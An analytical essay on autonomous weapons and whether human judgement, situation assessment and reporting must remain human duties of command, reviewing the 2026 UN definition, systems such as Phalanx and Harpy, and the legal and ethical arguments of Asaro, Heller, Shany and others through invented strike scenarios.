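# Autonomous weapons and the command duties of human judgement, situation assessment and reporting

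## What military command involves and what an autonomous weapon takes over

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Navies have used guns of this kind since the early 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning to extend their use to a wider set of targets, in places where civilians may be present. Lawyers, military ethicists and governments therefore disagree about which parts of an attack a machine may carry out. One answer starts from command, which is the legal authority to direct armed forces and responsibility for what they do under that direction. On this view, a weapon may do some of the work of an attack, but people must still judge whether to attack, assess the situation and report on it.

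### One strike from first report to last

The strike below is invented, but its steps come from the seven-step sequence in NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, for targets that turn up too late for the normal planning cycle. A surveillance drone is flying over a valley when a truck drives out of a wood and stops near a farmhouse.

1. Find (observing, first report). The drone's crew sees the truck and reports it. Staff at headquarters decide whether it deserves attention ahead of the existing plan.
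2. Fix (assessing). Analysts point more sensors at the truck, identify it as a rocket launcher, measure its position and make a first estimate of the risks. They also work out how long the chance to strike will last.
3. Track (observing, assessing). The crew keeps the launcher in view, so that nobody confuses it with another vehicle, and watches how civilians move around the farm.
4. Target (deciding, ordering). Staff check the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. They estimate the harm to civilians and make sure that no friendly forces are in the way. A commander with the authority to approve the strike does so and tasks an aircraft with it.
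5. Engage (supervising). The pilot releases the weapon while headquarters monitors the target and the attack.
6. Exploit (deciding). Commanders use any opening that the strike has created, for instance by moving troops through the valley.
7. Assess (final report). The pilot's mission report and cockpit video go up the chain of command with an estimate of the damage. Staff work out whether the strike succeeded, whether to repeat it and how to respond if it harmed civilians.

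Several people judge this strike. NATO lets senior commanders delegate the authority to approve an attack to the lowest practical level, but headquarters' approval of a target does not relieve the commanders below, including the pilot's superiors, of their own legal responsibilities.

Most of the early work is situation assessment, which means working out what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next, as the basis for a decision. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley gave the best-known account of what this work should produce, calling it situation awareness and dividing it into three levels. At the first level, perceiving, the drone crew sees a truck with tubes on its back, two people beside it and a tractor in the yard. The second level is understanding that the tubes hold rockets, that the two people are preparing to fire them, and that the tractor suggests someone still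 works the farm. At the third level, projecting, the analysts expect the launcher to fire within minutes and then drive to a village, where a strike would endanger many more people. An analyst who sees the tractor but takes the farm for abandoned has got the first level right and the second wrong.

Human judgement is a person's reasoned decision on whether and how to use force in particular circumstances. It relies on the situation assessment, but two commanders with the same picture of the valley could reasonably decide differently. One might strike at once, while the other waits until the launcher has left the farm, accepting that it will fire rockets in the meantime. Reporting means passing an account of the situation, or of the action taken, up the chain of command and to investigators. It happens both before and after the strike, and a mistake in the drone crew's first report can affect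 every later step.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted by consensus a report that defines lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, quotes and criticises the definition's central sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the blog EJIL: Talk!. The report defines such a system as a combination of at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This is a working description and binds no state. JURIST's *UN arms conference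 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in November that the conference that followed had produced no mandate for a treaty.

Shortly before the adoption, the Group's Chair put on record how the experts understood the words "capable of", according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. The Chair explained that a system's purpose and primary function make no difference, and that the Group had considered proposals to define the weapons by them but had not adopted any. On this reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode counts as an autonomous weapon even if its designers meant that mode for emergencies.

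The three verbs are harder to define. Nobody in the Group has seriously contested that to engage a target is to use force against it, but Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the Group's debates.

- A sensor detects that something is there.
- The system confirms that an object is the one it was sent to strike.
- The system matches an object against a target profile, the set of sensor features that makes it treat something as a target.
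- People draw up the target profile beforehand.
- Someone classifies the object as a lawful target.

"Select" now usually means matching against a profile. If it is to differ from "identify", it must mean choosing one candidate over others. The GGE on LAWS dropped "identify" from its May 2025 draft because the Chair took "select" to include it. Its December *Rolling text* (2025) restored the word because some delegations saw identification as a separate stage of targeting.

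A person always does some of this work, if only by writing the profile. The experts therefore had to say how much human preparation takes a weapon out of the definition. They excluded weapons for which a person chooses the specific target or a specific group of targets, but not those for which a person sets only a category of targets. The Chair's example of a specific group was a particular formation that the attackers had identified. So a weapon ordered to destroy the six tanks now parked on the north road would fall outside paragraph 25, while one ordered to destroy any tank in the valley would fall inside it.

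Sari regards the result as a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which tied them to the working of the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one node may spot a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and the nodes may swap roles from one attack to the next, so nobody can be sure in advance which machines make up the weapon. Sari adds that the test is capability, so a sensor might count merely because it could supply data for an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The Chair replied that the new wording means the same as the old.

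The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was more satisfied. In August, while the text was still in draft, it called paragraph 25 a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to weaken it. Sari's doubts seem well founded for networks, where the definition could cover equipment that also does a commander's intelligence work, but they matter much less for a single missile that carries its own sensor.

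### Remote control, decision support and Phalanx

A remote-controlled weapon does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, however far away its operator sits. The crew of an armed drone, for example, watches the video, picks the target and fires. Many guided weapons do not meet the definition either. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, mentions cruise missiles, which fly great distances alone but towards targets that a human chain of command has identified, selected and approved.

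A decision-support system gathers or sorts information, or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. Sari's examples include Project Maven, a US programme whose software detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data before it suggests a target. Neither system applies force itself. A person makes at least one decision between the system's output and a strike, though Sari notes that in some cases the person has little left to do but confirm the output. Such software can still take over more of the assessment than an autonomous weapon does, because a headquarters has far more data and computing power than a munition in flight.

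Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is the usual example of autonomy already in service. The US Navy began using it in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a hit without operator input during the engagement. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, points out that Phalanx has no meaningful capacity to tell a lawful target from a civilian one, or an enemy from a friend. Navies accept this because very little apart from an attacking missile comes in fast and low towards a warship at sea, so there is hardly any doubt about whether the target is lawful. People exercised their judgement earlier, when they decided that the setting made a mistake unlikely and when the ship's officers chose to switch the gun on.

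Whether Phalanx meets the definition depends on how the definition is interpreted. The British government argued in 2018 that such a gun detects targets using parameters its controller has specified and does not select them by its own reasoning. Under the Chair's 2026 reading, Phalanx probably qualifies because it can fire on a crewed aircraft without an operator's intervention, and its defensive purpose is irrelevant.

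Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to attack), gives people a smaller role. After launch it searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without anyone confirming the choice. Saxon concludes that the last human decision is to launch it. The manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a person always takes part in acquiring the target, yet it advertised Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously.

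Suppose the commander in the invented strike had sent a munition of this type to hunt rocket launchers in the valley. People would still have chosen the kind of target, the area and the moment of launch, but the munition would have found, fixed and tracked the launcher. The fourth step would have been missing for this particular launcher, because nobody would have looked at it beside an inhabited farm and approved the attack. In Endsley's terms, the munition perceives, and it has a limited form of understanding when it matches a signal to a profile, but it would have made no projection about the village down the road.

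Sari expects autonomous weapons to stay in this late part of the process for the foreseeable future. The most commonly cited counterexample is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a UN panel credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability after its reported use in Libya in 2020. Sari answers that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets.

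### The rules that call for an assessment

Any attack must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules apply directly to targeting.

- Distinction: attackers may aim at combatants and military objectives, and may not aim at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
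- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must take feasible steps to spare civilians.

Distinction sometimes needs very little assessment. An enemy missile, for example, is a military objective wherever it flies. Buildings can be much harder to assess. Under NATO's doctrine, an empty hospital that the enemy uses as a command post may become a lawful target, but a hospital that still treats patients keeps its protection. A sensor profile of the building alone would not be enough to tell which is which.

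Proportionality always depends on the circumstances, because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change. The farmhouse may be empty or full, and the attacker gains more by destroying the launcher before it has fired its rockets than after. The duty of precaution also varies, since what is feasible depends on the time and sensors available. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that these rules require qualitative judgements about the particular situation. The ICRC (2026), in a separate paper on IHL, goes further and holds that they presuppose "context-specific human judgement". The wording of the rules makes it fairly plain that they call for an assessment, but the claim that only a human being can make it needs a separate argument.

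### Answering for a duty and performing it

The claim that people must keep the duties of command can mean that a person must answer for those duties or, in a stronger version, that a person must perform them. Under the weaker version, a commander may let a machine find the target and match it to a profile, provided that an identifiable person is responsible for the attack and for the account of it afterwards. Command responsibility, the criminal liability of commanders for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish, is one legal way to ensure this. Under the stronger version, the commander may use sensors, software and staff, but a human being has to understand the situation, reach the decision and vouch for the report. One can hold the stronger version for the decision to attack and only the weaker version for reporting, where an automatic log might supply much of the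 account.

A policy paper from the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung sets out two objections to autonomous weapons that show how the forms differ. The first is that a weapon could do serious wrong to civilians without it being clear who is to blame, which would leave a responsibility gap. A clear rule that fairly placed responsibility on a person would satisfy the weak form. Such a rule would not answer the second objection, that leaving life-and-death decisions to algorithms violates human dignity, including the dignity of the soldiers who are killed.

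The ICRC takes the strong form on legal judgement, holding that "it is humans who must determine the lawfulness of attacks". Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, a position that requires something like the strong form. Corn, by contrast, argues that soldiers are themselves autonomous and that commanders already rely on trained judgement they cannot fully predict, so the test for a weapon should be whether it can match a soldier's compliance with the law. But this comparison leaves out the legal duties that a soldier takes on with a task and a munition does not. States have not settled the matter either. Türkiye joined the consensus of September 2026 on the understanding that the report's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL.

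For a weapon like Harpy, the choice between the two forms depends on when the target can be verified. According to Sari, the ICRC wants the operator to verify the target in full before launch. Sari objects that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, which nobody has found before launch. Part of the duty therefore falls after activation, when there may be only the weapon to carry it out. The proportionality assessment also has to wait, because nobody can weigh the harm of an attack on a target they have not yet verified. A defender of the weak form can accept this if the commander is responsible for how well the weapon verifies targets. A defender of the strong form has to confine such weapons to settings like that of Phalanx, where a judgement made beforehand covers nearly everything the weapon could meet, or give them up.

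## Deciding which duties must stay human: the arguments and the replies

The claim that command duties must stay human has a weak form, that a person must answer for them, and a strong form, that a person must perform them even if a machine could do so just as well. The weak form is much easier to establish. Ethicists and lawyers have offered five main arguments for keeping these duties human, based on what machines can do, what the law presupposes, an attacker's reasons for killing, the dignity of the person under attack, and the skills of the military profession. These arguments mostly address the decision to kill, so they may not all extend to situation assessment and reporting.

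### A soldier with one hand raised

An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. An armed drone is searching a hillside that all civilians have left. Its target profile covers people in enemy uniform, and after launch it attacks without human approval. The ICRC would prohibit such a weapon outright because it targets people. The drone's camera detects a soldier who is looking up at it with his right hand in the air. His rifle lies on the ground about a metre from his feet. His left arm hangs at his side, and the image does not show whether the arm is injured or the hand is holding something.

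Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". It also protects anyone the attacker should have recognised, in the circumstances, as out of the fight. This soldier has made about half of the usual surrender gesture. If that counts as surrender, the drone must not attack him. Otherwise he is a lawful target, although no rule requires anyone to kill him.

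### What machines can understand

The capability argument has two premises.

1. To attack lawfully, an attacker must understand the situation, including what the people in it are doing and why.
2. Machines cannot understand situations well enough.
3. Therefore a machine must not carry out an attack unless a person has understood the situation for it.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats this as the critics' core objection. Human Rights Watch illustrated it with a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise that she is afraid and that the children are playing, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

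The second premise is a claim about technology, so it can go out of date. Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, examined it in 2023 in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He thought a machine would do well if the guns were recognisably toys, because that is a matter of object recognition. If the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing as clear as "play" or "toy", he conceded that a human soldier would understand the scene better. He also expected that a machine with common sense would need artificial general intelligence, which he thought was decades away. That expectation now looks too cautious. General-purpose models in 2026 can interpret images, translate what the mother is shouting and give a sensible account of why she is afraid. It would be unwise to base a permanent rule on the claim that software cannot do this.

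A weapon might be unable to assess a situation reliably. A small munition carries far less computing power than a data centre, and it has to work through smoke, from odd angles and against people trying to deceive it. It could consult a larger model by radio, but a link good enough for that will often be good enough to send the picture to a person.

Combat in Ukraine has not settled the question either. *Bombs, Bots* reports broad use of increasingly autonomous systems there. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) gives the example of a quadcopter that flies itself once it has locked on to a target. His earlier examples, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, normally fly under human supervision. These drones are evidence that software can follow a target, which is much easier than judging whether a man with one hand raised has surrendered.

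The best-known reply compares machines with the people who would otherwise do the job. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers, because their designers can leave out the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. Arkin's design keeps the law's lasting prohibitions in a long-term memory that nobody can alter without two-key permission. Heller adds that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and gather information where a soldier would shoot. On the hillside this could save the man's life, because a nervous nineteen-year-old who cannot see the man's left hand may fire at once, while the drone can circle for another minute and look.

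But a stored rule protects only the people whom the software recognises as covered by it. A ban on attacking people who surrender does not protect a surrendering man if the drone classifies him as a fighter. Heller thinks this classification is easier than critics suppose, because it depends on how a combatant acts, whatever he is thinking. The ICRC's commentary on Article 41 describes a few recognised signs of surrender, such as laying down a weapon and raising the hands, or waving a white flag. A weapon can look for these signs much as it looks for a uniform.

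He is right that nobody has to read the man's mind. But the commentary introduces its description with the words "in general", and the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. A man with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, so a person or a program still has to decide whether an incomplete gesture is clear enough.

The capability argument therefore depends heavily on the setting. Heller expects machines to outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, and perhaps never, in close fighting in cities. Of the five arguments, this one applies most directly to situation assessment, since it is about understanding a scene. It also covers the parts of a report that interpret events, but not the record of times, positions and images, which a machine probably keeps better than a tired witness. The argument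 cannot support the strong form for long, because it requires people to do this work only while machines do it worse.

### What the law presupposes

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that people and states have a duty not to delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process. In his view, this duty would remain even if the software improved.

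1. The law allows an attacker to kill only after someone has determined that this particular use of force is legitimate.
2. Such a determination is an act of human judgement, in which a person considers whether a general rule applies to the case and how.
3. A machine's output is not an act of that kind, however accurate it may be.
4. Therefore a person must make the determination in each and every case.

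Asaro finds this requirement implicit in distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and would apply it to policing and border control as well as war. Proportionality best illustrates the second premise. In Asaro's account, a commander who weighs civilian lives against a military objective partly sets the value of each by making the judgement. If so, there is no right answer independent of that judgement, and it would make little sense to claim that a machine gets the answer right more often than a person does.

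Two Israeli legal scholars, Lieblich and Benvenisti, reach a similar conclusion through administrative law, the rules on how officials may use their powers over individuals. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), they start from their dissatisfaction with a debate that pits good results against moral principle. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016), written for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva, sets out the steps of the argument.

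On this account, most wars today set a state against an armed group in a place where no effective government protects the civilians. The attacking state decides their fate, much as an official decides the fate of an applicant, so it owes them some of what an official owes. Officials must consider each case. They may not bind themselves in advance with a rigid rule, partly out of respect for the individual and partly because nobody can foresee every case. In war, the same duty appears as the "constant care" for civilians that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires, and it lasts until the final moment before an attack. An autonomous weapon carries out decisions that people made earlier, so nobody is exercising discretion in that final moment, when the duty still applies.

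One reply is that the programmers and the commander exercise their discretion in advance, by building it into the system. Lieblich attributes this view to Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), whose *Out of the loop* accepts that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons but argues that others would be unlawful only if someone misused them. Lieblich argues that this view faces a dilemma. Commanders who cannot predict what the weapon will do have not really exercised discretion over the attack, but if they can predict it exactly, the weapon must be too simple to satisfy the law's complex standards. A weapon that they can adjust until the last second may not be autonomous. Programming the weapon to freeze in difficult cases does not help either, because noticing that a case is difficult takes discretion.

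The dilemma leaves out a middle position. A commander can know the limits within which a weapon will behave without predicting its every move, and a simple weapon can be good enough for a simple setting, as Phalanx is at sea. Lieblich's point about freezing is harder to answer. A designer could program the drone to hold fire whenever it detects a raised hand, but this would work only for the signs the designer had thought of.

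Heller complains that critics never explain precisely why compliance with the law always requires human judgement. He argues that much of the law already has a "machine logic". It divides the world into pairs, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, and mostly ties them to visible behaviour so that ordinary soldiers can apply them. This argument is persuasive for distinction but less so for proportionality, where Asaro does explain why human judgement is needed. Heller grants that machines would have particular difficulty judging whether civilian harm is "excessive", but doubts that soldiers do any better. They too have to compare things with no common measure, such as the loss of vital civilian infrastructure and the destruction of one tank with four soldiers. But people's difficulty with a decision does not show that it should pass to someone or something else, just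 as courts leave verdicts to jurors even though jurors often struggle with evidence.

Lieblich argues that some discretion must remain in attacks on soldiers, if only to determine whether a particular soldier is out of the fight, because the usual moral justification for killing soldiers is the threat they pose. On this view, discretion is needed on the hillside to judge whether a man with one hand raised is still a threat, even if the duty of constant care has nothing to apply to there because no civilians are present.

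Lieblich's legal argument holds only as long as machines cannot reflect on their own reasoning as people do, so it is partly a claim about capability. Asaro's has no such condition and supports the strong form, but only for readers who accept that only people can apply the law. Both arguments extend to situation assessment, since a commander cannot consider a case without understanding it. They allow the commander to use software for this if a person can question its output. They give less support for keeping reporting human. Asaro's notion of due process includes a right to question how a rule was applied and to appeal to human understanding, and an automatic record could satisfy that if an officer had to explain it.

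### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The second would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

The first argument for keeping these duties human is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine, which can only follow rules, cannot exercise it. This was more persuasive when people pictured a robot working through a written rulebook. Current systems learn from huge numbers of examples and can respond sensibly to cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But they may still learn the wrong feature. A drone trained on pictures of surrender, for example, might have learned to look for white cloth.

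The other argument from Purves and colleagues applies even if the machine performs perfectly. They argue that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons. A machine has no reasons of its own, so something is morally wrong with its killing even when every target is lawful. They ask readers to imagine a man who joins a just war because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but who kills only lawful targets. Many people would object to sending him if someone else were available, although the same enemies would die either way. A machine resembles a soldier who feels no hatred but is indifferent to the deaths he causes.

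Heller answers that this argument mistakes a tool for an agent. An autonomous weapon carries out a conditional instruction, for example to fire if the camera image matches an image in a database with a probability above 95 per cent and otherwise to keep searching. People chose the condition and launched the weapon, so if anyone's reasons matter, theirs do, just as they would if those people had fired an artillery shell.

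Suppose the man on the hillside has not surrendered and the drone kills him lawfully. The commander had a good reason to clear the hillside, but no one had a reason to kill this man at this moment, with his hand in the air, because no one knew about him. A human attack with a rifle differs in this respect. How much the difference matters depends on whether each killing needs its own reason or whether a reason for the whole attack is enough. Armies that use artillery have long accepted a reason for the whole attack.

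In a passage that Heller quotes, Purves and colleagues allow that a reduction in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection. They also worry that a machine without moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Arkin's locked prohibitions are meant to stop a machine from carrying out such orders, and Heller argues that soldiers carry out illegal orders far more often than they refuse them. But whoever holds the keys can unlock the prohibitions, and a government that wanted to massacre civilians would presumably hold every key.

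This argument applies almost only to the decision to kill. A situation assessment is good if it is accurate, whatever the motives behind it, and the same is largely true of a report. For the decision to kill, the argument supports the strong form, but only as one consideration, which saving enough lives could outweigh.

### Being killed without anyone having considered it

The former UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns held that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use lethal force. The underlying argument is that whoever kills a person, even an enemy soldier, owes them some recognition as a human being. Only another person can give that recognition, so a machine that selects and kills someone treats them as a mere object, even if the attack is lawful and painless.

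Heller's main reply is that this would condemn much of modern warfare. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills. Soldiers who lay down barrage fire aim at an area and hit whoever is in it. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range. In "signature strikes", American drone operators have attacked groups of men because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. The people under fire usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose them, and some might even prefer the machine, because a person could look at them and refuse to take pity.

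The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the military ethicist Neil Renic think that the comparison misses the difference between knowing a target's characteristics and understanding what a human target is, a distinction they draw in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). Soldiers who fire into a wood to find out whether the enemy is there may know nothing about the people they hit, but they understand what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. A machine can do neither, though Heller would say that the commander who launches it can do both. The disagreement is therefore about when someone must have this understanding, and whether it is enough to understand in general that people will die.

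The law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky offer a version that deals better with this reply. Shany concedes that it is hard to say what morally separates a soldier's lawful shot from a lawful attack by a weapon that people programmed and deployed. On this account, the difference is that the soldier can choose not to shoot. IHL permits a soldier to kill enemy combatants but does not require it. When George Orwell was fighting in Spain, he saw an enemy soldier running half-dressed along a trench and did not shoot him, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. A person at the trigger can always hold fire, for a good reason or for none. Autonomous weapons, in contrast, would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows.

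Heller gives three reasons to think that such mercy is worth less than it seems.

- It is rare. Figures from the Vietnam War suggest that about 90 per cent of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat, and someone who launches a rocket at a target fifty miles away has no occasion for pity.
- It does little for civilians. By one estimate, misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and compassion does not prevent mistakes.
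- It can cost lives. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers scared off a German who was enjoying the spring weather instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry, because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

These points weaken the case for compassion as a way of saving lives. They weaken Shany's argument less, because it does not depend on mercy being common or useful. A designer could program the drone to spare anyone with a raised hand, and the man on the hillside would then survive. On Shany's view something would still be missing, because no person would have spared him. People who care only about results will find this unimpressive, and Heller admits that there is no way to rebut a claim of this kind, since one either accepts its premise or does not. Accepting it, however, would mean ruling out autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer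 civilians.

The dignity argument covers the decision to kill a person and as much of the situation assessment as someone needs in order to consider that person. It doesn't cover reporting, nor does it cover an attack on an incoming missile, because a missile has no dignity to violate. Shany sees an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

### Keeping judgement in practice

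In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that moral judgement about force, including when to hold fire, is a skill that soldiers acquire by practising it in situations where it counts. If machines make more of these judgements, fewer soldiers will practise, and the profession will gradually lose the skill. Vallor calls this moral deskilling and compares it with the loss of skill in other occupations when machines took over the difficult parts of the work. The loss would matter beyond individual attacks, because professional virtues such as integrity and compassion help to separate legitimate military force from mere violence.

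Deskilling could undermine human supervision, which people propose as a safeguard. Suppose the drone, instead of attacking, sends a supervisor the picture of the man with one hand raised and allows thirty seconds for an answer. The supervisor has watched thousands of routine engagements but has never had to decide whether someone was surrendering. A human makes the decision, as the strong form demands, but may exercise little judgement in making it. Vallor therefore thought the risk would persist even where people supervised the machines and could intervene.

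An army could answer that it will train its people in simulators, as airlines train pilots for emergencies that most of them will never face. There may also be less skill to lose, given Heller's evidence. In one experiment, trained naval officers watched aircraft approach a ship in six realistic scenarios of 18 minutes each and judged how threatening they were. The officers neglected base rates and the reliability of their information, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did hardly better than novices. But the experiment tested whether people can identify threats, which is a different skill from knowing when a lawful attack would be wrong. Vallor's argument relies more on analogies with other occupations than on measurements of soldiers, so it shows that the risk is plausible but not how large it is.

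This argument applies to more duties than the other four, because people can forget how to assess a situation or write an honest and useful report just as they can forget how to judge an attack. But it requires only that enough people make enough decisions like the one about the man on the hillside to stay good at them, not that a person make that particular decision. An army could meet that requirement and still use autonomous weapons in much of its fighting.

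### Real soldiers and real machines

Heller's individual replies rest on a general charge that critics compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts on that reasoning. To show how far real soldiers fall short, Heller rewrites the story of the toy guns. The soldier is now a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has just watched a friend die. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. The soldier must recognise fear in the mother's face and play in the boys' behaviour, conclude that there is no threat, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. A mistake at any of these steps could lead him to kill the children.

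Psychologists believe that people make almost 95 per cent of their decisions by quick intuition, and Heller suspects that the share is higher still in combat. Intuition is prone to well-documented biases, and warning people about them or urging more care does little good. He concludes that insisting on human control during an attack is a mistake, because the person in control would have the same biases as a soldier, as well as others that come from working with machines, such as automation bias.

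In its place Heller recommends "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the fighting started, while they were rested and had time to think and argue, people would choose a lawful target, group of targets or class of targets. They would then make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. For the example of the hillside, certifiers might test the drone on thousands of images of people surrendering, including wounded people, and restrict its use if it failed. This would leave a good deal of judgement with people, but they would judge only types of situation and could not consider this particular man.

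Schwarz and Renic reject the charge of idealisation, saying that no critic they know of relies on people being mostly good in war. They argue that the law was made by fallible people for fallible people and presupposes human agency, so a more efficient machine does not simply take the soldier's place. They accuse Heller of idealisation in turn, for comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. His evidence that machines recognise uniforms well was a Chinese company's system that classifies photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy. They found that his figure of nearly 95 per cent for recognising guns came from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Software still has trouble recognising human actions when the viewpoint changes or the weather is bad, and there is too little data on violent behaviour to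 train it well. Surrender is a human action, often performed in bad conditions, so these problems bear directly on Heller's claim that a weapon could recognise it.

The legal scholar Marta Bo doubts that anyone can compare human and machine error rates. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and that states have not agreed on the error rate that would make a weapon indiscriminate. Test results also come from samples that may not resemble the next battle. Armed forces mostly plan to use people and machines together, which makes errors hard to attribute to either, because human choices shape the software and the software then shapes human choices.

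In his rejoinder, Heller accepts that people should be sceptical of companies' claims, but says his argument never depended on any particular level of performance. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers can. He adds that the problems of data and testing also apply to soldiers, since a machine can train on more situations than a person can and no army can expose its recruits to a realistic fear of death. He replies to Bo's point about teams that people should be in the loop only when the weapon is untrustworthy.

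The two sides disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. If the burden of proof lies with the state and good figures on human error do not exist, then Heller's own test rules out many uses for now. He points to psychological studies and to statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, which provide part of a baseline, but neither measures how often soldiers recognise a surrender. A navy could probably meet the burden for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it is hard to see how an army could currently meet it for the drone on the hillside.

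### Which duties the arguments protect

The capability argument supports only the weak form in the long run. It justifies strict limits today, especially where weapons would have to interpret human behaviour, but those limits should loosen if the evidence improves. States that object to autonomous weapons on this ground alone would then have to change their position.

Asaro's account of legal judgement and Shany's account of choice give the strong form better support. Asaro's applies to any attack that calls for a judgement of proportionality, even one aimed at an empty building next to an inhabited one, while Shany's applies whenever the target is a person, even where there are no civilians. Both rest on premises that a reasonable person can reject, and rejecting them becomes easier the more lives the machine would save. The argument from right reasons adds some support but would not be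 enough alone. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument supports the strong form as long as machines lack the kind of discretion they describe.

The five arguments show that whoever decides must understand enough of the situation to make the decision their own, and must be able to question what the software supplies. None of them shows that a person must carry out the whole situation assessment. The case for human reporting is weaker still. A machine may compile the record, provided that a named person checks it, explains it and answers for it. These conditions are also needed to avoid a responsibility gap. On Vallor's argument, armies should also keep people practised in all three duties, whichever of them they automate.

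"Human control" is too broad a term for these different requirements. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that people can control military AI in various ways and that workable policy needs to classify them carefully. Certification before the battle would satisfy someone who accepts only the capability argument, but someone who accepts Shany's argument would require a person to look at the man on the hillside before the drone attacks, with enough time and freedom to spare him.

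## Assessing the situation when machines supply the picture

It is hard for a commander to question information from software when software supplies nearly all of it. Most people in a modern headquarters see the battlefield only on a screen, where programs have merged radar tracks, video, intercepted signals and earlier reports into symbols. The symbol for a rocket launcher looks the same whether it is based on four good sources or one bad one.

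### Owning an assessment that a machine helped to make

Suppose that in the invented strike on the valley, software marks the truck beside the farmhouse as a rocket launcher, with 92 per cent confidence. The commander cannot redo the computation and does not need to. The commander can still do five things to take responsibility for the assessment.

1. Know the sources. The label may depend on one drone camera, or on a camera, a radar and an intercepted radio call. The commander should also ask how old each one is.
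2. Check at least one source independently. An analyst can watch the raw video without seeing the label, or a second drone can look from another side.
3. Ask what would show the picture to be wrong. If the tubes are irrigation pipes, somebody will probably start unloading them. If nothing the drone could see would change the commander's mind, the assessment has already ended.
4. Record doubt. If one analyst thinks the tubes are pipes, the log should show who thought so, when and why.
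5. Report the assessment upwards with its uncertainty. "Probably a launcher, from one camera, second drone in four minutes" lets a superior decide to wait. "Launcher at the farm" does not.

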